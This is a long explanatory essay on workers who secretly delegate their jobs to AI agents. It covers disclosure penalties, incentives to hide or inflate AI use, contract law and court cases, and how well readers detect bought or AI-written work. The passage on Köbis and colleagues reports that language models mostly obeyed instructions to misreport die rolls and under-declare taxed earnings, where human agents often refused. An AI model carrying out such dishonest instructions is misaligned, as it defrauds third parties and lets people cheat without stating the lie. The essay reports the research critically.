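In spring 2026 Atlassian, which makes software for teams, had 961 US knowledge workers judge the same email summarising a business proposal. They were 24 percentage points less likely to recommend the writer for a prominent project when told that AI had helped. Atlassian also reports that they rated the writer "10x lazier", but a ratio like that can come from a very small starting figure, so the 24-point drop is a better guide to the penalty. The writer's explanation for using AI made a modest difference. Of the workers, 51% would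 recommend someone who said it supported the team and the client, and 43% would recommend someone who said it saved time. Both did worse than a writer who did not mention AI.

In all of these experiments, participants judged strangers they would never work with. A manager who has read an analyst's reports for five years has other evidence, which should soften the penalty. The penalty may also extend beyond opinions, since *How Employee–AI Collaboration Influences Coworkers’ Helping Behaviour* found that coworkers give less help to employees who work with AI.

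Disclosure does not always lower trust. *Expectations and Practices around AI Disclosure in CS Research* (2026) describes a study by Akpinar and colleagues in which readers speculated about where the text of research abstracts had come from when there was no statement about AI. A disclosure settled their suspicions and made the abstract seem more trustworthy. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust* (2026) reports that disclosure in advertising raised trust in some cases and lowered it in others. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, Prajod (2026) gave 40 people news articles with no disclosure, a single line or a detailed account of how AI was involved, and only the detailed account lowered their trust.

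These exceptions do little to help someone who has delegated a whole job. In Akpinar's study, readers rated abstracts written entirely by a language model lowest for quality and trust, and abstracts written by a human and edited by a model highest for clarity. An honest disclosure of delegation has to say roughly how much the agent did, so it is closer to Prajod's detailed account than to the single line. An analyst who admits that an agent wrote the report can expect a bigger penalty than one who admits to using AI for the wording.

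Keeping quiet about AI use is also risky. In *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* (2025), Schilke and Reimann report that trust falls furthest when someone else uncovers the AI use. Long (2025), in *The disclosure dilemma*, found something similar in a 1,500-person experiment with public health messages. Telling readers at the start made the message less credible but protected the institution behind it, while revealing the AI use later substantially damaged trust in the source. But readers did not suspect AI in professional-quality messages when nobody told them. A worker who expects the same of a manager has to weigh the small but certain loss of trust from disclosing against the larger but unlikely loss from being found out.

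### Who keeps the saved time

Workers who disclose that they use an agent risk being judged lazy, and they also reveal how much time they have saved. The analyst's agent reduces a 40-hour monthly report to two hours of checking. If the analyst tells the firm, and it fills the other 38 hours with more work at the same salary, the analyst gains nothing and may look lazier to colleagues. If four such analysts at the firm all disclose, it learns that it has 152 spare hours a month, which is about one full-time job, and one of the four may lose their job as a result.

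An analyst who stays silent keeps the 38 hours a month but risks discovery. Suppose that, if discovered, the analyst would lose the job and need six months to find an equally good one, losing 960 hours' pay. If the analyst values a free hour as much as a paid one, staying silent is worth the risk as long as the chance of discovery in any month is below 38 ÷ 960, or about 4%. A 4% chance each month adds up to a nearly 40% chance over a year.

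At a 2% monthly chance of discovery, the analyst's expected loss from silence is about 19 hours a month, which leaves a net benefit of 19 hours. Disclosure would be the better choice if the firm let the analyst keep more than half of the saved time or paid an equivalent bonus, at least before counting any loss of standing. Few analysts would do this arithmetic, and many would tell the firm because they think it right. But an employer who takes the whole gain gives staff a reason to hide it, even when nobody disapproves of AI.

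A freelancer's incentive to keep quiet depends on how they charge. One with a fixed fee keeps the saved time even if the client knows about the agent, at least until they negotiate the next price. One who bills by the hour loses most of the fee by reporting the true hours. In the study by Hwang and colleagues, the few workers who never disclosed gave several reasons, including a fear that clients would undervalue their work. Others felt they had to use AI to keep up with competitors, and one mentioned people overseas who charge half as much.

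Surveys record the same fears among employees but rarely link them directly to hiding AI use. When the workforce-analytics company Visier surveyed 1,000 US workers, their main concerns about AI were job losses (24%), higher performance expectations (13%) and fewer chances to advance (12%), according to *Faking it* (McEachran, 2026). Cawley (2026), in *Younger workers are hiding AI usage from bosses*, links the hiding directly to younger workers' efforts to keep their jobs.

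Fear of dismissal can't be the whole explanation. Fortune (2025) reported a survey finding that 48.8% of employees hid their AI use to avoid judgment, as did 53.4% of top executives, who use AI most and presumably worry less about being replaced by it.

Other workers want to keep an advantage and may hide it from their colleagues. Cawley (2026), in *Are your co-workers hiding their AI skills from you*, describes workers who keep their prompting methods private for this reason. In the survey behind Mealha's article, 64% of nearly 10,000 workers had used AI to complete work they could not have done alone, and more than half said that it made them look more experienced than they were. For them, disclosing their AI use would mean giving up a reputation that may help them get promoted.

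### Workers who exaggerate

Some workplaces instead give workers a reason to exaggerate their AI use. In Visier's survey, 48% of workers admitted exaggerating their AI use or expertise to colleagues or leaders, which the company calls "performative AI". According to McEachran, workers are more likely to do this if their employer requires them to use AI or if they feel that managers judge them by how they engage with it. *Workers feel pressure to use AI and show off to bosses* (Hale, 2026) reports that employees overstate how much AI has helped them, even when it slows them down.

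Estimates of how many workers exaggerate their AI skills vary widely. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports a GCheck survey in which 63% did so. Lichtenberg writes that workers have largely stopped faking expertise, but WalkMe's question, about pretending to know about AI in meetings, was narrower than GCheck's. Some workers also claim to use AI when they don't. In a survey of 2,000 US and British workers published by Fortune (2026), 17% of those without guidance on AI pretended to use it when asked.

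Whether workers hide their AI use or boast about it depends mainly on how it affects their standing. They have reason to hide it where the employer bans AI, colleagues see it as laziness, or the firm has begun cutting jobs, and to boast where managers count how often staff use AI or include it in performance reviews. Atlassian's experiment supports this. Among participants who said their own teams celebrated AI use, the laziness penalty almost disappeared, and they rated AI users as more efficient than colleagues who did not mention AI. But Atlassian did not assign participants to these teams, which are most common in technology, so some of the difference may come from the kind of people who work there.

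The same worker can both exaggerate and hide AI use. Among the younger workers in the survey that Fortune reported in 2025, 28.4% exaggerated their AI use to some people and 13.5% played it down to others. An analyst at a firm with an AI mandate might win praise by telling the boss that AI has sped up every part of the job, but not say that an agent wrote the monthly report. The analyst is boasting about modern methods while hiding how little of the report is their own work. This may be why roughly three in four workers in a separate Atlassian survey said they were open about using AI, since people can admit to using it and still hide how much it does.

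Exaggeration also makes workers' own statements less useful to an employer looking for delegation. If a manager asks which reports AI wrote, a worker who wrote theirs by hand may say "most of them" to meet a target for AI use, while one whose agent did everything may say "it helped with the charts."

### Students and workers compared

Students who buy essays have a simpler reason for silence. No university permits contract cheating, so a student who told the lecturer would be confessing, like a freelancer who has broken a client's ban, and would risk their grade and degree. Students also have no saved hours to protect, because lecturers do not set extra essays for those who finish early.

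With AI, students are in a position closer to that of workers, because many courses allow some use of it. In *The Hidden Cost of Disclosure* (2025), Vetter, Farag and colleagues compared students at several institutions and found that those who disclosed their AI use were more likely to face accusations than those who hid it. This doesn't prove that disclosure caused the accusations, since students who disclose may also use AI more heavily. But a student who sees a classmate disclose AI use and then face an accusation will conclude that it is safer to keep quiet, much as an employee will after seeing a colleague admit to using AI and then miss out on a promotion.

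## Who is wronged, and when does it break a contract?

A lecturer sets an essay only to find out what the student can do. If a contractor wrote it, the university has learned nothing about the student, however good the essay is, and may award a degree on false evidence. An employer usually wants the report itself. If the analyst's agent gets the sales figures right, management can plan with them as well as if the analyst had worked them out by hand.

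Sometimes, though, a payer wants something from a particular person. A company may pay a senior lawyer for their judgement on whether to settle a case, a hotel pays a night receptionist to be there, and a firm that takes on trainees wants them to learn a skill. An employer also uses work done during probation to decide whether to keep someone, much as a university uses coursework to assess a student. How much secret delegation wrongs the payer depends largely on which of these things they were buying, and many contracts leave that vague.

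### The moral argument

The case against secret delegation runs like this:

1. The payer has a right to the worker's personal effort.
2. By hiding the agent, the worker leaves the payer with a false belief about who did the work.
3. The payer's money or trust rests on that belief.
4. So the worker obtains money or trust that the payer would not knowingly have given, and this wrongs the payer.

The usual reply to the premise about effort is that people pay for results. A client who orders a logo at a fixed price gets the logo either way, and few clients ask how many hours it took. Spanish courts took a similar view of an employee who, according to the Argentine newspaper El Cronista, spent 57 working hours watching series and football. The company argued that he had lost eight days out of 24. A court in Logroño ruled his dismissal unfair and told the company to reinstate him or pay €39,083.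 The regional high court rejected the company's appeal because its evidence did not show that he had left any of his duties undone. El Cronista adds that the company could not point to customer complaints, delays or a fall in output. The judges called his conduct blameworthy but thought dismissal too harsh a penalty. The ruling suggests that an employer who complains about a lack of effort may have to show that work was left undone.

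The reply fails when the payer asked for one person's contribution. Australia's Fair Work Commission, which hears employment disputes, set new rules for documents prepared with generative AI, in force from 20 October 2026. Anyone who uses AI in this way must confirm that witness evidence reflects what the witness knows, in the witness's own words, according to Dynamic Business' *AI helped a worker win a landmark case*. A statement that an agent wrote could be entirely true and still be useless, because the commission wants to know what the witness remembers.

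A worker can object to the premise about false belief by arguing that nobody discloses tools. Accountants don't announce that they used a spreadsheet, and this misleads no one because every client assumes they did. Whether silence deceives therefore depends on what people expect, and expectations about AI are changing. In the experiments in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people played economic games in which they could hand decisions to a language model without the other player seeing it. They did so for about 41% of decisions, and they expected others to do it too, rating that belief 2.86 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their payoffs were no lower than those of players who knew they faced a human (0.71 against 0.69 on an index), but they also knew that hidden delegation was possible.

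Most clients do not yet expect an agent to do the whole job. Few of the clients Hwang and colleagues surveyed encouraged freelancers to automate all of it, so a client who receives a file made entirely by an agent probably has a false belief about how it was made. If most clients came to expect agents to do whole jobs, not mentioning the agent would stop being deceptive and would no longer meet the definition of undisclosed delegation. A direct lie would still be deceptive, such as when an analyst who had an agent write a report answers "yes" to a manager who asks "Did you write this yourself?"

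Employers who urge their staff to use AI weaken the premise about pay and trust. If a founder tells engineers to automate whatever they can and sets salaries knowing that they will, the founder isn't paying them in the belief that they wrote the code themselves. Many employers are less clear. A firm may buy everyone a chatbot licence, praise its use in meetings, and still decide how many analysts it needs on the assumption that a report takes a week. The firm has encouraged using the chatbot, but it may not accept an agent doing 38 of the 40 hours of work. An analyst could ask, and being reluctant to do so is a fairly good sign that the firm would object.

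### Who should keep the gain?

Some workers accept that they are hiding their use of agents but say that the saved time is rightly theirs. They found the method, often learned it in the evenings, and will take the blame if the agent makes a mistake, while the firm still gets the work at the agreed price. They also argue that an accountant who becomes twice as fast through experience isn't expected to hand back half of the salary.

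The firm can answer that it pays a salary for a working week and that everyone can see how fast an experienced accountant works. It also supplied the data and perhaps the software. Colleagues on the same pay may be doing work that the analyst now has time for. Which side is right depends on details such as whether the contract specifies hours or tasks, and on what the firm would do with the information.

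Disclosure can cost a worker the job, though the law limits this in some places. Pak (2026) reports in *A tech worker in China is laid off and replaced by AI* that a court in Hangzhou ruled in favour of a senior tech worker whose company had replaced him with AI. Workers with such protection have less excuse for secrecy, but most people would sympathise with an unprotected worker who expects to be dismissed for being honest.

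Still, a claim to a fair share of the gain is a reason to bargain over it. A worker who secretly keeps the whole gain decides the split alone, as does an employer who takes the benefit of every saved hour.

Undisclosed delegation can harm others besides the payer. Colleagues who write their own reports look slow beside the analyst, and a manager may raise everybody's targets to match output that no unaided person could produce. A firm's customers may also rely on a signature that represents less of the signer's own work than they think.

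### Four workers

Suppose a freelancer charges $50 an hour, spends five hours instructing an agent and checking its work, and bills the client for 30 hours. The client pays $1,500, of which $1,250 is for hours that nobody worked. All the premises hold, and the invoice would be just as false if the freelancer had finished in five hours without AI. If the freelancer had instead charged a fixed price of $1,500 for the same work, there would be no false statement, and the client could complain only that the freelancer didn't disclose using an agent.

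Olsen, the salaried developer at the roofing company, halved his hours, by his own account, and delivered what his employer asked for. The pay-for-results reply is strong here, since a small roofing company presumably wants working software and may not care how he makes it. The company did lose the chance to give him more work. His position would be worse if he had told his boss that a one-day task had taken three, or if colleagues had relied on him to understand code he had never read.

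A therapist who counsels clients by text message could let an agent write the replies. The client is paying for a person who listens, so even a reply as good as the therapist's own is not what the client bought. The client has also confided in a software company without choosing to, and the therapist may miss a sign of danger because no human is reading the conversation. The therapist can't argue that the client is paying only for results, because the therapist's attention is part of the result. Using software to turn appointment times into invoices raises none of these problems.

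*A person with two full-time jobs.* If agents cut each job to 20 hours a week, one person can do both in an ordinary working week. Each employer believes it has bought all of that person's working time, and one of them may be getting advice from someone on a rival's payroll. The main deception is hiding the second employer. Two part-time contracts that pay for finished tasks and allow outside work would remove most of the objection, but hiding the use of agents would still raise the same questions as in Olsen's case.

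### The harms

Unchecked errors are the best-documented harm because courts publish their complaints about them. In August 2026 Menzi Fakude, a commissioner at South Africa's state body for settling labour disputes, relied on a judgment that does not exist when he allowed six former Post Office employees to pursue claims of unfair dismissal. Broughton (2026) reports in *South Africa* that Sean Snyman, an acting judge of the Labour Court, thought Fakude had apparently used AI without checking it. The court treated the ruling as void because the Post Office's legal protection during its financial rescue barred the claims, not because of the nonexistent judgment. Both sides had gone to a commissioner for a person's reading of the law and probably did not get one.

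Lawyers have made the same mistake. Complex's *Law Firm Fined for ‘Hallucinated’ AI Material in OnlyFans Case* reports that a US federal judge ordered the law firm Hagens Berman and one of its partners to pay $10,000, and a co-counsel to pay $3,000, after AI errors appeared in four briefs. El Cronista reports that Colombia's Supreme Court also penalised a lawyer in 2026 for filing legal material invented by AI.

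These cases show careless checking more than secrecy, since a lawyer who disclosed using AI could have made all the same errors. Secrecy adds to the danger because readers who don't know about the agent have no reason to check more carefully. Opposing counsel's job includes looking up the citations in a legal filing, but an analyst's monthly report has no such reader, so a wrong figure in it could go unnoticed for years.

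Delegation can also expose data, since an agent can't write a sales report without the sales figures. The British law firm Penningtons Manches Cooper warns in *Generative AI in the Employment Tribunal* that people who put an employer's confidential information into a public AI tool may well be committing a data breach or a breach of confidentiality. An employee who delegates secretly has to guess which files the tool may see, because asking the IT department would reveal the delegation.

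Someone also has to be able to answer for the work. Law Gazette describes a British tribunal claimant who alleged that she lost her job for raising concerns about mouldy cheese. She had used ChatGPT to write her statement and submissions, adding her own details. Her documents were wordy but relevant, while her spoken arguments were vague, and Employment Judge Adkinson had a strong feeling that she was "pursuing a claim she does not understand". The gap between her documents and her understanding showed because she had to explain her case in person. At work, a similar gap may show only when something has gone wrong and the manager asks the person responsible to explain why.

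Loss of skill is harder to document. The workers in Use.AI's survey who needed AI for some of their work may never have had the missing skills. Still, an analyst who goes two years without explaining a fall in sales will probably get worse at it. The analyst may accept that loss, but the employer can't agree to it without knowing about it, and may promote the analyst to a job that depends on the missing skill.

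### Does delegation make people less honest?

A worker who delegates may also behave worse than one who does the work. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, *Nature*, 2025) reports 13 experiments that tested this. In the basic version, participants watched ten die rolls on a screen and reported each result. They earned as many cents as the number they reported, so they could earn more by reporting a higher number than they saw.

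The first study had 597 participants. Some reported the rolls themselves, and the rest used one of three interfaces to instruct a simple machine that reported for them.

| Who reported | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each result | About 95% |
| A machine with rules | Chose which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| A machine with training data | Picked one of three example datasets, ranging from honest to always reporting six | About 50% |
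| A machine with a goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The second study had 801 participants, and those offered a machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and the results among them were nearly identical. Köbis and colleagues explain the pattern by how morally uncomfortable each way of delegating makes cheating. A person who writes the rule "if the roll is one, report six" has to state the lie explicitly, while a person who turns a dial towards profit gets the same money without doing so.

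The 15% partly reflects a strict definition. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, so a participant who set it one notch away counted as a partial cheat. The main findings still held when the researchers analysed the reported numbers themselves.

The later studies are closer to how people use AI agents, because participants wrote their instructions in ordinary language. The researchers had 390 people write instructions for both a human agent and a machine, and another 975 act as the human agents. The writers described about a quarter of the instructions as asking for some cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. Human agents often refused to cheat outright, even though they earned more by obeying, while the language models mostly complied.

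Köbis and colleagues then repeated this with a more realistic task. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to declare their earnings, with 35% of the declared amount going to the Red Cross as a tax. This time, people did intend to cheat slightly more when they instructed a machine. On average, they wanted a machine to declare 82.9% of their earnings and a human agent to declare 85.0%. Across the two tasks, human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models carried out about 95% of them in the die task and about 60% in the tax task.

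In the die task, three of the four models still cheated most of the time when the instructions included general reminders about fairness and integrity. An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, placed at the end of the user's message, reduced cheating the most.

The four models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are now old, and current ones may refuse more often. No one in these experiments hid an agent from an employer. An analyst who tells an agent to report the sales accurately is like the participants who asked for honesty, and nearly all agents, human or machine, obeyed that request.

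The experiments are relevant to secret delegation because workers can give an agent vague instructions. An analyst who would never type in a false figure might tell an agent to "make the quarter look strong" and not ask how it did so. A junior colleague given the same instruction might object or mention it to someone. If the agent is hidden, nobody else at the firm has seen the instruction.

### What contracts require

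Contracts and employment law rarely mention AI agents, so the legal question is usually whether the worker has broken an older duty. These duties vary by country, but several are common.

One duty that undisclosed delegation might breach is the duty to do the work personally. An employee can't normally send a cousin to do the job, and the German Civil Code, for example, presumes that people who agree to provide services will provide them in person. It is unclear whether using an AI agent breaks this duty, because a court could see the agent as a tool the employee uses, however much of the work it does, rather than as another person. An employer might have a stronger case arguing that the employee misled it.

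Freelancers often have more freedom to delegate, since a contract for a finished product may let them use subcontractors, but this usually depends on the agreement. On a US legal advice site, a client who had discovered that two years of paid website articles were all AI-generated asked how to get the money back. The lawyer who replied, Arrasmith (2024), said undisclosed AI use might be a breach if the contract explicitly required original, manually produced content. This general answer has no legal authority, but it follows ordinary contract reasoning.

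Platforms also have their own rules. When a client complains, the freelance site Fiverr considers whether the client made their expectations about AI clear, and whether the delivery reflects the freelancer's own effort or is raw AI output. If it finds that the freelancer misrepresented their AI use, it may cancel the order, refund the client in full and take action against the freelancer's account.

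Employees also owe a duty of fidelity, which means serving the employer in good faith and not working against its interests. Keeping quiet about a fast method does not obviously break this duty. Courts have been harder on conflicts of interest that an employee conceals. In *ECLI:NL:RBOBR:2025:3492* (2025), the Dutch court Rechtbank Oost-Brabant upheld an instant dismissal partly because the employee had done side work that created such a conflict and had not been open about it. That reasoning would apply to many people with two secret jobs.

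Confidentiality is often the easiest duty to apply to AI, because the breach depends on where the data went. Law At Work's *Unfair and unlawful dismissal or gross misconduct?* (2026) describes an employee who passed confidential information from company systems to an outsider and gave misleading accounts when the company investigated. The tribunal found gross misconduct. An AI provider is also an outsider, but a worker can more plausibly claim not to have thought of it as one. Wolters Kluwer (2026), writing about Australia, advises that an employer has a stronger case if it told staff not to put confidential information into unapproved systems and trained them on the rules. The case is harder to make if the employer has no AI policy, or if staff had unrestricted access to the tool from a work computer.

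### The Beijing ruling

A case from Beijing's Chaoyang district shows how much those rules matter. Ms Wu did legal compliance work at an insurance company and had signed several confidentiality agreements. In July 2024 she uploaded a table of problems found in company audits, which she had compiled and edited herself, to an outside AI platform to help her make slides and analyse the data. A month later the company dismissed her for a serious breach of its information security rules and withheld her bonuses. The state broadcaster CCTV (央视新闻) reported these details in *员工用AI做PPT遭辞退，公司被判赔4.6万元* (2026).

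According to 中国之声's *员工使用AI辅助办公遭辞退，法院判了！* (2026), from China National Radio, the court considered three questions:

1. Did she mean to break the rules? The company's own regulations applied only to intentional breaches. Her managers had recommended the tool, and she used it to do her job better.
2. Had the company forbidden it? It had no rule against outside AI tools and had given no training on them.
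3. Did the company prove any harm? It did not show that the table was confidential or that anything had leaked. The fact that AI platforms generally keep user data was not enough.

The court cancelled the dismissal and ordered the company to pay her a little over 46,000 yuan, and the company lost its appeal. In the newspaper *Workers' Daily*, a judge said more generally that using outside AI for routine work breaks no company rule if the employee has no bad intent, creates no real risk of a leak and causes the firm no loss (陈, 2026, *员工使用外部AI工具辅助办公遭辞退，法官提示*).

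The ruling would be a poor defence for an analyst who secretly delegates a report, even one who could claim to meet all of those conditions. Unlike such an analyst, Wu prepared the table herself and used AI for part of the task, with a kind of tool her managers had suggested, so the court had no reason to ask whether the company was mistaken about who did her work. The ruling's point about missing rules could still help the many employees whose organisations have no policy on generative AI.

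### False hours

A British tribunal reached the opposite result over false time records, upholding the dismissal of Sharon Wiltshire, a senior finance co-ordinator at Bath Spa University Students' Union. HRreview's *Tribunal upholds dismissal of remote employee who falsified timesheets* describes how the union compared her timesheets with its computer log-in records and found discrepancies of 53 hours over 11 weeks, or nearly five hours a week. The discrepancies occurred only when she worked remotely, and the records for her office days matched closely.

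Ms S Wiltshire suggested that someone might have altered her timesheets, but Bath Spa University Students Union did not believe her and dismissed her for gross misconduct. In the Employment Tribunal's *Ms S Wiltshire v Bath Spa University Students Union* (2025), Judge Manjit Hallen found the dismissal reasonable and wrote that falsification "strikes at the heart of the relationship of trust and confidence".

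Wiltshire's case did not involve AI, but it may be the best guide to how a tribunal would treat a worker who bills an agent's time as their own. She lost because she had put false hours in writing, and the match on office days made an innocent explanation hard to believe. The Spanish company, by contrast, had proof of idle hours but not of neglected duties.

Log-in records don't always show whether an employee worked. In July 2026 a court in The Hague set aside a dismissal that relied on them, partly on privacy grounds and partly because, as Law & More's *Login monitoring and summary dismissal* explains, absence from the network does not prove that no work was done. Undisclosed delegation can create the reverse problem, because an agent can be active on the network all day while the employee isn't working.

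### Hidden AI use itself

No court seems to have ruled yet on whether hiding an AI agent from an employer or client is by itself a breach of contract, though some cases come close. In Australia, the Fair Work Commission upheld the dismissal of a software developer named Wibmer who had used AI to draft workplace messages. The Australian Computer Society reports that the commission objected that the messages lacked nuance and were out of proportion to their subject matter. Wibmer called AI a "collaborator" and said he had reviewed and edited the drafts. The ruling concerned the messages he sent, so he would presumably have lost even if he had written them unaided.

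The closest thing to a test is a disciplinary case in Spain. In May 2026 the CGPJ, which governs the country's judges, opened proceedings against a magistrate who had uploaded a case file to ChatGPT and used it to draft the judgment. apd.cat's *The CGPJ opens proceedings against a judge who used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that the magistrate had forgotten to delete the questions typed into the chatbot. But a specific rule forbids judicial decisions without human supervision in Spain, and few employees have anything similar in their contracts.

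One likely reason for the lack of rulings is that an employer who suspects a hidden agent can often act on something easier to prove, such as a false timesheet, an upload of confidential files or a lie in an interview. The employer then doesn't need to ask a judge whether the secrecy alone would have been enough.

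## Can a manager or client tell by reading the work?

Nearly every employer already reads the work it pays for. A manager reading an analyst's monthly report might notice something odd without any software or access to the analyst's computer. To test how often readers notice, university researchers bought assignments from essay companies, so that they knew which ones no student had written, and gave them to experienced markers.

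### Markers with no warning

Lines, a historian at the University of New South Wales, ordered 26 essays about the end of the Second World War from 13 websites, half at undergraduate and half at master's level. Three academics graded them, and none suspected that students hadn't written them. According to Times Higher Education's *Essay mills turning out high-quality essays undetected* (2016), the essays cost between A$166 and A$713, and 18 of the 26 passed, two of them with the highest grade. Turnitin, the software that universities use to find copied passages, flagged only three.

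Some of the essays contained clues. Ghostwriters had swapped words using a thesaurus, written in American English, or left their own name as the file's author. Several of the master's essays failed because the writer seemed to have misunderstood the question. But a marker who assumes that students wrote all the essays will probably think the student was confused.

Medway, Roper and Gillooly (2018) got the same result with a different subject in *Contract cheating in UK higher education*. Posing as a management student, they bought essays on branding from two companies for £250 and £370.50. Ten academics who taught the subject graded both essays, knowing they were helping with research but not what it was about. None of them detected the ghostwriting.

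The ten academics also disagreed widely about quality. Their marks ran from 40 to 75 for the first essay and from 50 to 85 for the second, and one academic gave the first 40 and the second 70. This weakens a common reason for suspicion, that a piece of work is too good for the person who handed it in. When experts' marks for the same essay vary this much, a sudden improvement may depend more on who is judging the work than on any change in how it was written.

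Some of the 13 graders may have privately doubted who wrote the essays, but nobody asked them, so these results don't establish a detection rate of zero.

### Markers told to look

In the pilot study *Can markers detect contract cheating?*, Dawson and Sutherland-Smith (2018) gave seven experienced markers the same 20 psychology assignments, 6 bought and 14 by real students, and told them to find the bought ones. The markers identified 62% of the bought assignments (sensitivity) and correctly judged 96% of the students' own work to be genuine (specificity). With so few markers, the true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 76%.

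Their larger study, *Can training improve marker accuracy at detecting contract cheating?* (2018), involved 15 markers: five in genetics, four each in psychology and nutrition, and two in marketing. Each marker judged 20 assignments from their own course, attended a three-hour workshop and then judged 20 new ones. Each set of 20 again contained 6 bought assignments and 14 genuine ones.

For the workshop, the researchers picked the four assignments in each subject that markers had most often misjudged in the first round, without telling the markers why. Markers from the same course spent 20 minutes on each assignment as a group. They argued over whether it was bought and noted the clues, then learned the answer and revised their notes. In the last hour, each group wrote a list of warning signs, which the researchers emailed to them before the second round.

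The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| | Before the workshop | After the workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Bought assignments flagged (sensitivity) | 52 of 90 (58%) | 74 of 90 (82%) |
| Genuine assignments not flagged (specificity) | 174 of 210 (83%) | 183 of 210 (87%) |
| Flags that were right | 52 of 88 (59%) | 74 of 101 (73%) |
| All judgments that were right | 226 of 300 (75%) | 257 of 300 (86%) |

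The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but the small rise in specificity could be due to chance. Even after training, about one in four accusations was wrong, in a set where 30% of the work was bought. Accusations would be less reliable in a workplace where fewer people delegate.

The workshop may not explain all of the improvement. No comparison group judged both piles without training, so the markers may have improved through practice, or the second pile may have been easier. Results also varied widely between subjects. In marketing, sensitivity rose from 33% to 100%, but with two markers that was an increase from 4 correct flags to 12. The researchers also had to assume that the students who volunteered their work had written it themselves.

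Still, asking people to look for bought work seems to matter a great deal. Deakin University cites its 740 judgments to counter an American television test in which none of four former admissions officers picked the one bought essay out of five. That test is weak evidence that nobody can spot bought work, because only four people tried, once each.

Dawson and Sutherland-Smith refused to publish the markers' lists of warning signs, partly because the lists differed so much between subjects and partly because essay companies could have used them to improve. But guidance for teaching staff from Deakin University (2018) gives a few examples. When a psychology task asked for theories of development, essay companies supplied medical theories. Bought work often lacked sections such as tables and figures, as well as the theorists covered in the course. Markers need to know the course to spot most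 of these signs, and the guidance warns that knowing about contract cheating is not enough.

### Spotting text from a language model

Those assignments came from human ghostwriters. When a language model writes the text, most people do no better than guessing. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) describes six experiments in which 4,600 participants judged AI-written profiles correctly only 50–52% of the time, and reports that training raised accuracy on text from GPT-3, an early model, to only about 55%. Professional readers do slightly better. *Is it Cake or is it AI?* (2026), a review of this research, includes a study in which 63 university lecturers read excerpts in the style of German theses and recognised 57% of the AI texts and 64% of the human ones.

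Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) tested a newer model in *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a much smaller model rework real posts from before 2020. The 214 participants could tell reworked posts from originals with 49% accuracy, and when unsure they assumed that a human had written the post. More detailed instructions made the AI's involvement easier to spot, even when they included a request not to sound like AI. The models were reworking human drafts, so this was AI assistance and not delegation, but it does show how little a reader can learn from polished wording.

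Readers who often use AI for writing do much better. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired nine people on Upwork to judge articles of under 1,000 words. Half came from publications such as the *New York Times* and *National Geographic*, and a language model wrote the other half from the same titles and subtitles. The four people who rarely or never used AI for writing flagged 57% of the AI articles and about 52% of the human ones as AI-written, which is close to guessing, but rated their confidence at 4 out of 5. The other five, who used AI for writing all the time, flagged 93% of the AI articles and only about 3% of the human ones.

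These five then judged another 240 articles, some written by models instructed to paraphrase or to sound human. Their majority opinion was wrong about one article in 300. They looked for words that models overuse, such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures, and vague, optimistic conclusions. The inexperienced readers tended to attribute any fancy word or neutral tone to AI, and expected human writing to have better grammar, although people make more mistakes than models do.

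Individual experts were less reliable than the group. One flagged at least 87% of the AI articles in each of the first three rounds, but only 17% of those from o1-pro, a model none of the five had seen before, and none when the o1-pro articles were also written to sound human. This expert had relied too much on informality as a sign of a human author. Another wrongly flagged 30% of the human articles in the round with Claude. These models all date from 2024, and a manager who has learned to recognise one model's habits could fail to recognise the next model's writing without realising it.

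A firm could copy the method by paying five heavy AI users to read each document and accepting the majority's judgement. At the study's rate of $2 per reader, checking a short article would cost $10, though *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) reports that general-purpose AI models can now do such reading as well as specialised detectors. The test covered only articles that were wholly human or wholly AI. The analyst's report is likely to be mixed, since the analyst spends two hours changing what the agent wrote, and much of the report is charts and figures.

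### What a manager knows

The analyst's manager has read their reports for years and can compare new ones with old ones. None of these readers could do that, and the markers at Deakin saw only anonymous work. If the analyst's reports used to arrive late, with typing errors and strong opinions, and now arrive early, error-free and neutral, the manager has reason to wonder whether the analyst still writes them.

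A change in an analyst's writing style could have several causes. The analyst may have written the whole report and asked a chatbot to correct the English, which many employers allow. A colleague who has an agent do all the analysis and then rewrites the text by hand will sound the same as before. An agent can also imitate a person's old reports if it has access to them. Style may show that AI was used on the wording, but not who did the analysis. And if an analyst has used an agent since the first month in the job, the manager has no earlier style for comparison.

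The manager also knows the project, which should help just as knowing the course helped the markers. If sales in the north fell because a warehouse closed, and everyone on the team knows it, a report that blames the weather would stand out. Ghostwriters make such mistakes because they never went to the lectures. But the analyst went to the meetings, and can mention the closure in the agent's instructions or add it to the report afterwards. Secret delegation therefore removes many of the clues that gave bought essays away, at least when a competent employee delegates.

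In other respects managers are worse placed than markers:

- They rarely have twenty answers to the same task, which probably helped the markers see what a normal answer looked like.
- Nobody has usually asked them to look, and the markers with no warning caught nothing.
- They almost never find out whether a suspicion was right, while the workshop gave markers the answer after every argument.

If managers checked for AI use and did as well as the markers before the workshop, they would wrongly suspect about three of every 20 people who did their own work. Long checking sessions may also make them less accurate. In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), an experiment with news texts, participants improved over the first 15 to 20 judgments, but after about 30 they became less accurate and answered "fake" more often.

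Clients of freelancers usually have less evidence, since they may know the worker only from a profile and a few messages. The clients Hwang and colleagues surveyed thought they could spot AI use around half the time, but the confidence of the inexperienced readers on Upwork suggests that such self-ratings are unreliable.

The Deakin results should transfer best to places where many people answer the same brief, such as a publisher that receives guest articles, a recruiter who sets every applicant the same exercise, or a client who orders 50 product descriptions from ten writers. Such a firm could run its own version of the workshop by having agents answer old briefs and mixing their answers with ones from before 2022. It would have to repeat the workshop with each new generation of models, as the expert who failed on o1-pro shows.

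### Errors and the Deloitte report

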